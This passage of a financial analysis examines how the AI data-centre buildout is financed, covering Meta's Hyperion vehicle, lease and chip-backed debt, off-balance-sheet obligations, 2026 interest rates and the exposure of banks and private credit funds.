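Under American accounting rules, a company must include a vehicle like this in its own accounts if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the vehicle's economic performance and takes a significant share of its losses or gains. Meta manages the construction, will run the property and will be its only tenant at first. But it concluded that the activities that matter most are those involved in marketing the campus to others, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling buildings. Meta does not control those activities, so it leaves the venture's debt out of its accounts.

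Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, the label auditors use for especially difficult judgements. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a capital-markets trade magazine, called the deal "designed for invisibility" and argued that the accounting treatment is hard to reconcile with the economic risk that bond investors think they are taking. The investors bought the bonds largely because they trusted Meta to pay.

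Two further accounting rules keep Meta's lease and guarantee commitments off its balance sheet for now. A company does not record a lease as a liability until the lease begins, which for Hyperion will be in 2029. It records a guarantee of this kind only when payment becomes probable, and Meta says payment is not probable.

Meta's positions are in some tension. Accounting rules would make it count more than four years of rent if it were reasonably certain to renew, and the guarantee would be harder to dismiss if it were likely to leave. Both positions can hold if Meta hasn't decided whether to renew, or if it expects the campus to keep its value. But if Meta did leave, the main reason would probably be weak demand for computing, which would also reduce the value of the campus.

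Meta discloses in the notes to its accounts that it could lose at most $45.99 billion on the venture, including its stake, future contributions, rent and the full guarantee. That is far more than the $27.3 billion of bonds because it counts both the rent and the guarantee on the same buildings. Meta would lose the full amount only if the campus became worthless.

Meta has since used a similar structure for a data centre in El Paso, Texas. Funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of the project, and a vehicle called Sopaipilla Investor is raising $12.5 billion of debt, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*. S&P gave the debt a preliminary rating of A+, the same as Hyperion's.

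### Construction debt that depends on one tenant

A developer can also build a data centre for a single technology company that owns no part of it. In Washtenaw County, Michigan, Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone set up a vehicle to build a 974-megawatt campus, which Oracle will use to supply OpenAI with computing capacity. The vehicle is issuing $14 billion of secured notes, which the rating agency KBRA (2026) rated BBB in May.

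An Oracle subsidiary has leased all four buildings, and Oracle guarantees the leases. Under these "triple-net" leases, the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, which leaves more of the rent for lenders. If OpenAI stops paying Oracle, Oracle still owes the rent, so the noteholders are exposed mainly to Oracle and only indirectly to OpenAI.

If Oracle also stopped paying, the lenders could normally seize the land, the buildings and the leases, and look for another tenant. The debt is $14 billion for 974 megawatts, or about $14 billion per gigawatt. That is close to Hyperion's $13 billion, so the debt appears to pay for the buildings rather than the chips, as it does at Hyperion. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, but they can lose value quickly if local demand disappears. An unfinished building is worse collateral because the lenders would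 have to find more money to complete it before anyone paid rent. KBRA names construction risk among its main considerations.

BBB is four steps below Hyperion's A+ and two above speculative grade. The weaker rating probably reflects the tenant more than the building. If Oracle became less creditworthy, its guarantee to the Michigan noteholders would lose value, and so would its own bonds.

Notes of this kind usually pay a fixed rate. Bank construction loans usually have a floating rate and come due soon after the building opens, when the developer hopes to replace them with cheaper long-term debt. Dalio's argument about rising rates therefore applies much more to these loans than to the notes.

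### When the chip supplier guarantees the rent

Some tenants are too financially weak to satisfy lenders, so a supplier guarantees their obligations. In August, Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion of obligations at an Ohio campus that the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins and declines over 20 years, according to *How to Read an AI Headline*, an analysis of company filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Nvidia pays only if a specified tenant becomes insolvent or misses a payment and does not make it up.

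Nvidia profits if its customers fill the campus with its chips. The guarantee supports those sales by letting a developer borrow against the lease of a tenant that lenders might not otherwise accept. But Nvidia would have to pay when one of the largest users of its chips was in trouble, and its other sales might be falling then too. Such a guarantee protects a lender that already holds Nvidia's bonds less than it protects one whose other loans have nothing to do with AI.

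### Loans secured on chips

Neoclouds borrow against their chips. A neocloud typically sets up a separate company that buys chips and holds a contract to rent them to a customer. The customer's payments go first to running costs and debt payments, and the neocloud gets what remains. If the separate company defaults, the lenders can take the chips and the right to the customer's payments.

In July 2025, CoreWeave announced a $2.6 billion loan of this kind to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. The rate floats at four percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark based on overnight lending. Without protection against rate rises, an increase of one percentage point would add $26 million a year in interest on the full amount. In October, SpaceX lined up roughly $40 billion to pay for Nvidia chips, about 15 times as much, though the terms may differ from CoreWeave's.

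The market price of chips hardly matters to the lender while a customer with a long contract keeps paying, but it matters a great deal if the customer fails. Suppose a vehicle borrows $80 million to buy $100 million of chips and repays the loan in five equal annual instalments. The table shows what the chips would be worth under three assumptions about how fast they lose value.

| End of year | Loan outstanding | Chips lose value evenly over six years | Chips lose 35% of their value each year | Chips lose half their value each year |
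|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $64 million | $83 million | $65 million | $50 million |
| 2 | $48 million | $67 million | $42 million | $25 million |
| 3 | $32 million | $50 million | $27 million | $13 million |
| 4 | $16 million | $33 million | $18 million | $6 million |

If the chips lose the same dollar amount of value each year, the lender is always covered. If they lose 35% of their value each year, a default after two or three years leaves the lender slightly short. If they lose half their value each year, a default after two years leaves a gap of $23 million, nearly half of the outstanding loan. Faster repayment would narrow the gap, but the vehicle would then need higher rent or have less cash to spare.

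### How long chips keep their value

Company accounts are one indication of how long chips last. At the end of March 2026, Meta owned servers and network equipment that had originally cost $106 billion, and it recorded $4.38 billion of depreciation on them in the first quarter. At that pace, it would write off the average amount it held during the quarter in about 5.8 years. But large companies' estimates differ. At the start of 2025, Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its own from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

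These estimates reflect how long a company expects to use a chip, which can differ greatly from how long the chip keeps its resale value. A five-year-old chip might still be useful to Meta, which has already paid for it and can give it simple tasks. A lender that seizes the same chip has to find someone to rent or buy it, while newer chips do more work for each unit of electricity. If the old chip costs more to run than its output is worth, its value is close to zero even though it still works.

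Scarcity can keep old chips valuable for longer, because customers who can't get enough new chips pay for old ones. The rating agency Moody's expects demand for AI computing to stay strong in 2027 while shortages of chips and power slow construction, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). The shortage supports the value of lenders' collateral now, but it is weak evidence of what that collateral will be worth in 2029, because companies are spending heavily to end the shortage.

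Resale values could then fall quickly. Lenders might seize chips from several failed neoclouds at once and sell them into the same weak market. Feeley (2026) argues in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* that the mismatch between private credit loans and short-lived chips is so serious that the American government may end up bearing the risk. That outcome would depend on politics as well as chips, but Feeley is right to focus on the collateral's short life. A lender holding chips can't wait ten years for demand to recover, whereas owners of unused fibre could.

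In May, a group of advisers to the New York Fed (2026) discussed the resale value of data centres, what AI services would cost if prices reflected the full cost of providing them, and how much demand would remain at those prices. Chip values depend heavily on that demand. If AI companies currently sell computing below cost and later raise prices, some customers may leave, and the chips that served them would lose value well before they wore out.

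### How much lies outside reported debt

In a November count, the Federal Reserve found that seven large technology companies had more than $3 trillion of obligations that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Over $1 trillion of this is leases that have not started. The other $2 trillion or more consists of guarantees and contracts that commit companies to pay for goods or services whether or not they use them, Lichtenberg reports.

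Moody's estimated in September that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle alone had about $2.8 trillion in off-balance-sheet obligations, up from $350 billion in 2023, according to 杨 in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*. Cape Fear Advisors recalculated the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

| Type of obligation | Moody's, five companies | Cape Fear Advisors, seven companies |
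|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | Over $1 trillion | $1.14 trillion |
| Purchase contracts | $1.57 trillion | $1.93 trillion |
| Guarantees | $137 billion | $115 billion |
| Total | About $2.8 trillion | $3.18 trillion |

Most of the difference in purchase contracts comes from Nvidia, which had $279 billion of commitments for supplies and capacity that Moody's left out. The difference in guarantees is harder to explain. Cape Fear Advisors found only about $83 billion at the five companies Moody's covered, so the two must define guarantees differently. Neither figure appears to include Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee in Ohio, which came after the dates they cover.

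These totals are already out of date. Meta's leases that had not started rose from $182.9 billion in March to $355.7 billion in September, and its firm purchase commitments rose from $237.7 billion to $454.5 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). The two September figures together were about ten times Meta's long-term debt of $80.9 billion.

Not all of this is hidden debt. The Fed describes the figures as "not directly comparable" with debt on the balance sheet. They add up many years of payments at face value, whereas a lender cares what those payments are worth today. Suppose a company signs a 20-year lease for $5 million a year, $100 million in all, with rent starting in three years. At an interest rate of 6%, those payments are worth about $48 million today. If this lease were typical, $1.14 trillion of leases would be equivalent to about $550 billion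 of debt. Shorter leases would bring the figure closer to $1.14 trillion.

The $550 billion is still a large addition to the roughly $770 billion of debt that Moody's calculated for the five companies at mid-year. It is only a rough guide to the additional leverage, but a better one than the $3 trillion headline figure.

Purchase contracts are less like debt, because the company gets something it may need in return. Alphabet's $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content include ordinary business costs that have nothing to do with AI. But firm contracts make it harder to stop spending. Meta has to pay about $121 billion under its contracts in 2027, up from the $82 billion it reported three months earlier. That is more than half its annual revenue at the pace of the first quarter of 2026. If demand for AI fell, Meta could cancel future plans but would still owe much of this money.

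Adding these obligations to the Fed's figure of more than $1.1 trillion for public AI debt would also count some money twice. Hyperion's bonds may be part of that total, while the rent that will repay them appears among Meta's leases. An estimate of the system's borrowing should include the bonds, and an estimate of Meta's obligations should include the rent and a realistic share of the guarantee.

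### Whether the structures hide leverage

One argument that these structures hide leverage is the growing gap between reported debt and actual commitments. Meta's 2026 balance sheet includes neither Hyperion's bonds nor most of the rent that will repay them. Rating agencies see information that ordinary investors lack, and Mark Habib of S&P said in October that the largest hyperscalers may carry more AI debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). Michael Barr of the Fed warned that opacity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

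The other view is that these obligations are disclosed and that lenders choose to take the risk. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's total from public filings and found that guarantees for other companies made up only about 4% of it, or about 7% with Nvidia's Ohio guarantee. Moody's says that the five companies follow American accounting rules and will not have to pay every commitment in cash. Hyperion's lenders competed for the bonds, studied Meta's guarantee and received a higher yield than Meta pays on its own debt.

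There is a fairly strong case that the hyperscalers themselves disclose enough. Meta publishes its maximum loss on Hyperion, and S&P based its rating of the bonds on Meta's promises rather than treating Beignet as an independent company. An analyst can find the main figures in the notes but has to make some assumptions.

The case is much weaker further down the chain. The seven companies' filings do not show how much a private developer has borrowed, what other loans depend on the same tenant, or whether a neocloud's customer can pay. At the Ohio campus, Nvidia's guarantee is public, but the Fed's count excludes OpenAI's rent and SB Energy's building costs. A lender that understands its own contract may still not know how many other lenders are relying on OpenAI, or how many would try to sell similar collateral if OpenAI failed.

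Brill says credit investors increasingly want faster repayment, finished buildings, stronger leases and more safeguards on collateral. Hyperion's bonds lack some of these features. They financed a building site and run until 2049, and the tenant can leave after four years. Investors who bought the bonds in 2025 can't renegotiate those terms and depend instead on Meta's guarantee.

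## Whether rising rates have made AI borrowing more expensive

AI debt has clearly become more expensive. In October 2025 Hyperion's lenders accepted a fixed 6.58% until 2049, when Meta could borrow in its own name for about 5.44%. A year later Meta was paying 7.35% on its own bonds due in 2046, almost two percentage points more than its earlier rate, or about $480 million a year on $25 billion of borrowing. Dalio blamed interest rates in general, but for some companies the premium lenders charge over government yields matters at least as much.

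### How far yields have risen

The Federal Reserve directly controls only very short-term rates. In January 2026 it kept its policy rate, which applies to overnight loans between banks, at 3.50% to 3.75%, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026). It has raised the rate once since then, by a quarter of a percentage point on 16 September, as Roytburg reports in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (2026).

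The ten-year yield, which investors set by trading government bonds, has risen much further. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) put the increase since the Iran conflict began at about 50 basis points, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reported another 25 to 30 by late July. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) reported a further rise of about 35 basis points by mid-September, to 5%. Together, these increases imply that the yield started at a little under 4%.

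The yield peaked on 7 October, the day Dalio spoke in Singapore. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Fall in Asian Trade; Wednesday's Fed Decision, Comments Awaited* (2026) gives the peak as 5.365%, the highest in 24 years. The November figure below comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Ease as 10-Year Rate Stands at 4.9167%* (2026) and the December figure from EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026).

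| Date in 2026 | Fed's policy rate | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Iran conflict | 3.50–3.75% | A little under 4% |
| 16 September | 3.75–4.00% | 5.0% |
| 7 October | 3.75–4.00% | 5.37% at the peak |
| 4 November | 3.75–4.00% | 4.92% |
| 2 December | 3.75–4.00% | 5.07% |

The thirty-year yield, which matters more for the longest AI bonds, moved similarly in the autumn. 金融界 reports that it was 5.61% on 5 October. It was down to 5.30% on 4 November.

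Dalio was right that rates had risen sharply, but in the two months after he spoke they fell slightly instead of going "much higher". They may rise again. Traders fully expect another quarter-point increase from the Fed on 9 December, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026), and at least three by the end of 2027. But the ten-year yield already reflects those expectations, so it would probably take more than those increases to return it to its October peak.

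### Whether AI borrowing pushes rates up

The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, supports Dalio's second step, that the supply of debt raises interest rates. At his September press conference, Warsh said that hyperscalers were competing for capital and that this "partly explains the increase in yields". He also cited a stronger economy and the Iran war. Roytburg points out that Warsh left out the federal deficit, the explanation most bond investors give.

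Others give AI a smaller role. PIMCO called its effect on government bonds "overstated" and attributed most of the rise to Iran and investors' realisation that Warsh was willing to raise rates. PIMCO lent heavily to Hyperion, so it has some interest in investors staying calm about AI debt. But the Fed's September minutes give a similar ranking, attributing part of the increase to expected Fed policy and strong economic data. They mention AI borrowing only as one of several further causes suggested by market commentators, alongside geopolitics and uncertainty about the Treasury's bond buyback programme.

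Neither Warsh nor the Fed's staff put a number on the AI effect, but research on government debt allows a rough estimate. Budget economists, including those at the Congressional Budget Office, often assume that each extra percentage point of federal debt relative to GDP raises long-term rates by two or three basis points. The $570 billion of AI debt that Morgan Stanley forecast for 2026 is a little under 2% of American GDP. If AI debt affects rates as federal debt does, it would account for about five basis points of a rise of more than 100.

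That estimate could easily be too low. The rule describes slow changes in federal debt, and the Fed noted in June that holders of Treasury bonds had become more sensitive to price, so extra supply may now move yields more. Still, if the true effect were five times as large, it would explain only about a quarter of the increase. The same arithmetic weakens the popular explanation that deficits pushed yields up. The federal deficit is roughly three times as large as the year's AI borrowing, so the rule would imply a rise of about 15 basis points, and investors knew about the deficit long before yields rose sharply.

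The timing also poses a problem for Dalio's argument. The ten-year yield fell by about 45 basis points between 7 October and 4 November, while hyperscalers kept borrowing. Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet began their $50 billion run of debt sales in the last week of that period. Other forces easily outweighed any pressure those sales put on rates.

Yields outside the United States also suggest a broader cause. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026) reports that on 27 November the ten-year government yield was 5.195% in Britain and 4.921% in the United States, although British companies need to borrow far less than the hyperscalers. This evidence is not decisive, because heavy American borrowing can raise yields elsewhere as investors move money between countries. But oil prices and expected increases in central bank rates affect both countries more directly.

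AI can also raise interest rates in a way that doesn't depend on debt. Data centres use chips, memory and electrical equipment that other buyers also want, which pushes up prices and gives the Fed a reason to raise rates. The Fed's preferred measure of inflation reached 3.8% in August, far above its 2% target. Its staff attributed most of the increase over the previous year to tariffs, energy and supply costs, and price increases for consumer technology linked to the AI buildout. According to 李丹's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026), a Chinese account of the Fed's minutes, many officials said in October that AI demand was still straining supplies, and several thought the price increases were spreading to other industries. Almost all officials expected to raise rates further, but the Fed voted 10–2 to wait.

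This would happen even if the hyperscalers paid for everything from their own cash flow. It also means higher rates may hurt others first. *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Fed about to raise rates in a way that would hurt ordinary businesses and households without slowing the AI boom. If the companies causing part of the inflation barely respond to higher rates, the Fed has to slow spending somewhere else.

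Dalio's second step therefore gets the direction of the effect right but explains only a small part of the rise in rates. The AI buildout probably raises rates a little by adding to the supply of bonds, and perhaps somewhat more by adding to inflation. The Iran war and the Fed's change of course better fit the size and timing of the increase.

### What lenders charge AI companies on top

Lenders to AI companies became warier in the summer. In one week of July, the spread on Alphabet's ten-year bonds rose by 12 basis points and the spread on Meta's by 16, while the average for investment-grade bonds rose by only 2, according to 许. The spread on SpaceX's ten-year bonds had risen by almost 50 basis points since the company sold them on 23 June. Because these are spreads, a general rise in interest rates can't explain the changes.

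Companies selling new bonds often have to offer a new-issue concession, a slightly higher yield than their existing bonds pay. Amazon had to offer a larger one than usual to sell $25 billion of bonds that month. Nvidia and SpaceX had sold theirs at reasonable rates, but the bonds then fell in price, disappointing investors who were used to quick gains on new issues. That gives buyers a reason to demand a larger concession next time. Travis King of Voya Investment Management said investors also keep some money back for the next sale because everyone knows more bonds are coming.

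Investors told the Wall Street Journal in July that they worried about the volume of bonds, not the companies' ability to repay them. In September, the Fed's market staff likewise attributed hyperscaler spreads that "remained wide" to heavy issuance and the bonds' long maturities. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, disagreed. He noted that the price of insurance against a hyperscaler default was rising, while the price for banks, which sell even more bonds, was steady. He concluded that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' ability to pay, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*.

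Slok's evidence is useful but not conclusive, because heavy issuance can also raise the price of insurance. Investors who already own a lot of Oracle bonds and can't avoid buying more may take out insurance to limit their risk. Comparing borrowers helps to separate the explanations. By Brill's count, Meta and Oracle each sold about $25 billion of bonds in 2026, yet Oracle pays 1.3 percentage points more on bonds due in the same year. The volume of this year's sales can't account for that gap, so lenders must also be judging the companies' finances.

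The thirty-year Treasury yield was about 5.3% in early November. Subtracting it from the rates on the 2046 bonds gives the following rough estimates of each company's spread, assuming that all three companies sold the bonds around that time.

| Borrower | Rate on bonds due in 2046 | Approximate spread | Spread as share of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.15% | 0.85 points | 14% |
| Meta | 7.35% | 2.05 points | 28% |
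| Oracle | 8.65% | 3.35 points | 39% |

Microsoft borrows at rates only slightly above the government's, so its borrowing costs depend mostly on the general level of rates. Dalio's argument fits Microsoft best, although the company needs the money least. If Treasury yields fell by one percentage point, Oracle would benefit too, but it would still pay 7.65%, far above any rate Microsoft has faced in this boom.

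Meta falls in between. Its long-term rate rose by about 1.9 points in a year, while the ten-year Treasury yield rose by about one point between early 2026 and November. Higher government yields therefore account for roughly half of the increase, and a wider spread on Meta's debt accounts for the rest.

Microsoft's spread is close to the average for all investment-grade companies, which Brill puts in the high 70s of basis points. Meta's is more than twice the average, although Meta has a much better credit rating than the typical investment-grade company. Part of the difference comes from the bonds' length, because lenders usually charge a larger spread for 20 years than for five or ten. But John Queen, a bond manager at Capital Group, saw bonds from hyperscaler-type companies rated AA or A trading like bonds rated BBB or BB. A BB rating is below investment grade. Queen called this "a tale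 of two markets", because spreads for most other companies remained unusually low.

Brill takes the calm in the broad market as a sign that heavy AI borrowing has not damaged it, but the average spread can stay low even when some borrowers pay much more. If a tenth of the market had a spread of 150 basis points and the rest had 70, the average would be 78. The low figure is good evidence that lenders have not lost faith in companies generally, but they could still have serious doubts about AI borrowers.

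Other companies still face high borrowing costs. Brill also reports that the total yield on investment-grade bonds is near the 80th percentile of its range over the past decade. These companies pay more because government yields have risen, even though lenders trust them as much as before. Some of that trust may depend on AI. Brill told Chief Investment Officer that banks, utilities and industrial companies benefit from the buildout, and that nobody really knows how creditworthy they would look without it.

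Wider hyperscaler spreads may have made government bonds more attractive. The index provider MSCI noted in September that hyperscaler bonds had once traded almost like government debt and so competed with Treasuries for the same buyers. As spreads widened, the hyperscalers' bonds became more like ordinary corporate bonds. On this view, AI companies' borrowing pushes up the government's borrowing costs less as lenders grow more distrustful of those companies, which would weaken the link Dalio described.

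### When higher rates reach a borrower

Beignet, the vehicle that borrowed for Hyperion, still pays a fixed 6.58%, while Meta now pays 7.35% on its own new bonds. Higher rates have instead reduced the value of the debt Beignet's lenders hold. If a buyer today wanted 7.35%, a 6.58% bond running to 2049 would be worth about $92 per $100 of face value, or a little more because the debt shrinks over time. Lenders who sell have to accept that loss, though they will still get every promised payment if they hold the bonds to the end.

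Higher rates immediately raise the cost of new borrowing, and most hyperscalers plan to borrow heavily. Interest costs on floating-rate debt also rise quickly, but they follow short-term rates, which have hardly moved. The Fed's policy rate has risen by a quarter of a point in 2026, while the ten-year yield has risen by more than a full point. A quarter-point increase adds $6.5 million a year to the interest on CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan for its OpenAI contract.

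CoreWeave is probably paying about $13 million a year less in interest on that loan than when it signed in July 2025. The Fed's range was then 4.25% to 4.50%, half a point above today's. If the Fed makes the three increases that traders expect, the loan will cost $19.5 million a year more than it does now. CoreWeave would then pay slightly more than in July 2025, assuming that it hasn't repaid part of the loan or bought protection against rate rises.

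The floating rates on developers' construction loans have changed little, but the long-term rates at which developers must refinance those loans have risen a lot. A developer that planned in early 2026 to refinance at 6% might now have to pay 7% or more. Tenants usually agree to the rent before construction starts, so the developer can't pass on the difference unless the lease allows it.

### What an extra percentage point costs

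For the industry as a whole, the direct cost is small. An extra percentage point of interest on $570 billion of new debt is $5.7 billion a year, less than 1% of what the five largest hyperscalers are likely to spend on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026. If borrowing continued at that pace for five years, the extra interest would reach $28.5 billion a year, a large sum but smaller than Amazon's free cash flow shortfall in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

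Chips are a much larger expense than interest for a company that owns everything in its data centres. If a company borrowed the whole $41 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for a one-gigawatt campus, an extra percentage point of interest would add $410 million a year. The computing equipment, which makes up two-thirds of the cost, would lose about $5.5 billion of value a year if it lasted five years. The extra interest would add about as much to annual costs as the equipment wearing out four months early. Whether the chips last three years or five therefore matters more to a lender than whether interest rates are 6% or 7%.

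Queen gives another reason why higher rates have not slowed the hyperscalers. He questions whether their managers care about an extra half or full percentage point of interest if they expect AI investments to return 30% to 50%. Ryan Jungk, who manages corporate bonds at Newfleet, complained in July that the companies did not seem to mind flooding the bond market with debt. Both men have an interest in persuading borrowers to pay more, but the companies did keep borrowing as yields and spreads rose, which supports their view. Alphabet and Meta have also turned to selling shares, which suggests that the price of debt has affected how they pay for data centres more than how many they build.

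Higher rates do more damage to investors who own a building and have borrowed most of its cost. Suppose a data centre brings in a fixed $10.3 million a year after expenses for 15 years and is worth nothing afterwards. At an interest rate of 6%, that income is worth $100 million today:

value = income × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) / 0.06 = $10.3 million × 9.71

If the owner borrowed $80 million of that, their stake is the remaining $20 million. The table shows how the stake shrinks as rates rise. The last column gives the cash left each year if the owner had to borrow the $80 million at the new rate and repay it in equal instalments over 15 years.

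| Interest rate | Value of the income | Owner's stake | Loss on the stake | Cash left each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $100.0 million | $20.0 million | – | $2.1 million |
| 7% | $93.8 million | $13.8 million | 31% | $1.5 million |
| 8% | $88.1 million | $8.1 million | 59% | $0.9 million |

At an interest rate of 8%, the income is worth 12% less than at 6%, but the owner loses 59% of the stake because the debt has not shrunk. The owner can still pay the instalments from the rent until the rate reaches about 9.6%, provided the tenant keeps paying. Higher rates can therefore sharply reduce the value of an investment long before they cause a default.

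The trouble comes earlier if the owner has to refinance. The building is now worth $88.1 million, so a lender that will advance only 80% of its value would offer about $70.5 million at 8%. The owner would need another $9.5 million to repay the old loan. Without it, the owner may lose the building to the lender, even though the building is full and earning enough to cover its instalments. Within the AI buildout, Dalio's argument works best for heavily indebted developers whose loans come due soon, and applies much less to a company like Microsoft.

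### The November sell-off

A fall in share prices soon seemed to prove Dalio right. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its biggest one-day drop in 19 months, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nvidia lost 9%, its rival AMD lost 17%, and CoreWeave also fell sharply. The index was then nearly 12% below its last record, set on 6 October, the day before Dalio gave his warning at the Singapore panel.

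Tech stocks fell because Democrats had swept the midterm elections two days earlier and investors feared tighter limits on data centres. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links the losses to voters' rejection of data centres. KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*, a CNN report, adds that a Democratic victory in the Texas governor's race had raised concern about investment there. The Straits Times mentions funding worries only among the further pressures analysts expected. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* also cites high valuations, which fits Dalio's view that AI shares were expensive but isn't evidence about debt.

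Interest rates are an unlikely trigger because they had been falling. On the day before the crash, the ten-year yield was about 45 basis points below its October peak. The Nasdaq had already lost roughly 7% from its record by then, which means much of the decline happened while borrowing was getting cheaper. Earlier rate rises could have had a delayed effect, but anyone arguing this would need to explain why shares reached a record when yields were almost at their highest.

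In October, Rohit Sipahimalani of Temasek had named regulation as a possible trigger, which was closer to what happened. Regulation affects lenders differently from a rise in rates. If governments restrict new data centres, chipmakers lose orders and half-finished projects may lose their value, but completed buildings could become more valuable because they would be scarce. Hyperscalers would also need to borrow less, which might reduce the spreads on their existing bonds.

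AI companies could still sell bonds in the run-up to the crash. Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet sold $50 billion of debt from 29 October through 5 November. Two weeks later, investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares, so the market for new shares also recovered quickly. Brill's article, published on 30 November, describes the broad investment-grade spread as still in the high 70s. However, his issuance figures appear to stop in October, and if his spread figure is equally old, it can't show how lenders reacted to the crash.

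The episode is a weak test of Dalio's theory. It shows that AI shares can fall a long way without a rise in interest rates or a missed debt payment, and that companies can still raise money after one bad day. In the telecom bust, by contrast, share prices stayed low for years, and companies that had counted on selling new shares ran out of cash. The 12% fall left Alphabet and Microsoft able to borrow and put no comparable strain on the weaker companies that depend on them.

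## How losses could reach banks and private credit funds

In his E15 column of 14 October, a week after Dalio spoke in Singapore, the economist Dominik Stroukal argued that the risk lies in the growing use of debt to pay for AI, which could hurt banks and credit funds if the borrowers get into trouble. He thinks it is too simple to call the AI boom a classic bubble, because profitable companies with large cash flows lead today's market, unlike in the dot-com years.

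Stroukal writes that Dalio warned of extreme valuations and unrealistic profit expectations. Reports from Singapore show that Dalio also talked about debt and interest rates, so he and Stroukal disagree less than the column implies. The warning about lenders is probably Stroukal's rather than Pástor's.

### Who holds the debt

There seems to be no complete public breakdown of AI debt by type of lender. The BIS describes the main holders but gives no amounts for any of them. Hyperscalers borrow mostly by selling corporate bonds, which insurers, pension funds and bond funds commonly buy. Private credit funds and other institutional investors hold the debt of the special-purpose vehicles that own data centres, and banks provide those vehicles with funding lines.

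The data on where AI companies borrow are better, and they give a rough idea of which lenders are exposed. The figures below come from the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, which took its private credit estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Market | AI share of new debt | AI share of outstanding debt |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds in dollars (five hyperscalers only) | Over 15% from January to early May 2026 | 3% at the end of 2025 |
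| American high-yield bonds | 41% in the first half of 2026, excluding refinancing | 1% at the end of 2025 |
| Private credit | 34% in 2025, up from 9% in 2024 | Low at the start of 2026 |

The Bank judged that the small amount of outstanding debt had helped contain the danger, but warned that this was changing quickly. Heavy issuance takes time to change what a typical lender owns. Suppose a bond market has $100 billion outstanding, $3 billion of it from hyperscalers. In one year, companies sell $20 billion of new bonds, 15% of them from hyperscalers, and other companies repay $12 billion of old ones. The hyperscalers' share rises from 3% to 5.6%. At that pace, the share would take many more years to approach 15%.

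The OECD estimate probably means that about a third of new private lending in 2025 went to AI, but data on one type of fund suggest that AI's share of outstanding loans is much smaller. *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a BIS paper, examined business development companies (BDCs), American funds that lend mostly to mid-sized companies. BDCs had lent about $115 billion to software firms, about a fifth of all their lending and more than 80% of their lending to technology companies.

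These figures imply that BDCs had lent about $575 billion in total, of which less than 5%, or $29 billion, went to technology companies outside software. Some data-centre loans may be listed under property or another heading. Even so, other private credit funds, especially those that manage money for insurers and pension funds, probably made most of the AI loans.

Private credit funds also disclose less than banks do. In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) article, *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks*, Adrian (2025) called for fuller data on the assets, leverage and liquidity of nonbank lenders.

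Indirect lending makes banks' exposure to AI harder to see. If a bank lends to a fund, and the fund lends to a vehicle that builds a data centre, the bank's accounts show a loan to a financial company. A count of banks' loans to technology companies would miss that loan, but adding it to the fund's loan would count the same money twice. The Bank of England warned that financial firms may not know their full exposure to AI.

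The firm that buys a bond may not be the one that would bear a loss on it. PIMCO and BlackRock bought bonds that financed Meta's Hyperion campus, but both firms mainly invest money for clients. Those clients, which could be insurers, pension funds or households, would bear most of any loss.

### Direct loans from banks

A bank that lends to a data-centre developer loses money if the developer defaults and the building sells for less than the developer owes. The developer's own stake absorbs losses first, then the bank's profits, then its capital.

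A reliable total for these data-centre loans is hard to find. In 2002, American regulators reported both the total of US banks' telecom and cable loans and commitments, $45 billion, and how much of it was in trouble. Similar figures for data centres would be the most direct test of Stroukal's claim about banks.

There is also no well-documented 2026 case of a large bank loss on a data centre. The closest recent evidence is two large American corporate defaults in 2025, neither by an AI company. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) found that a wide range of lenders had been exposed and that the impact was limited. It said that such a mix of lenders can help absorb losses, but raised concerns about the lack of transparency over who is exposed.

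Bank capital could absorb a fairly bad outcome. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee will keep its benchmark for major banks' capital at 13% of their risk-weighted assets. A bank with $100 billion of such assets would hold $13 billion of capital at that benchmark. If $5 billion of those assets were AI loans and the bank lost 40% of that money, its capital would fall by $2 billion, to about 11.2% of the remaining assets.

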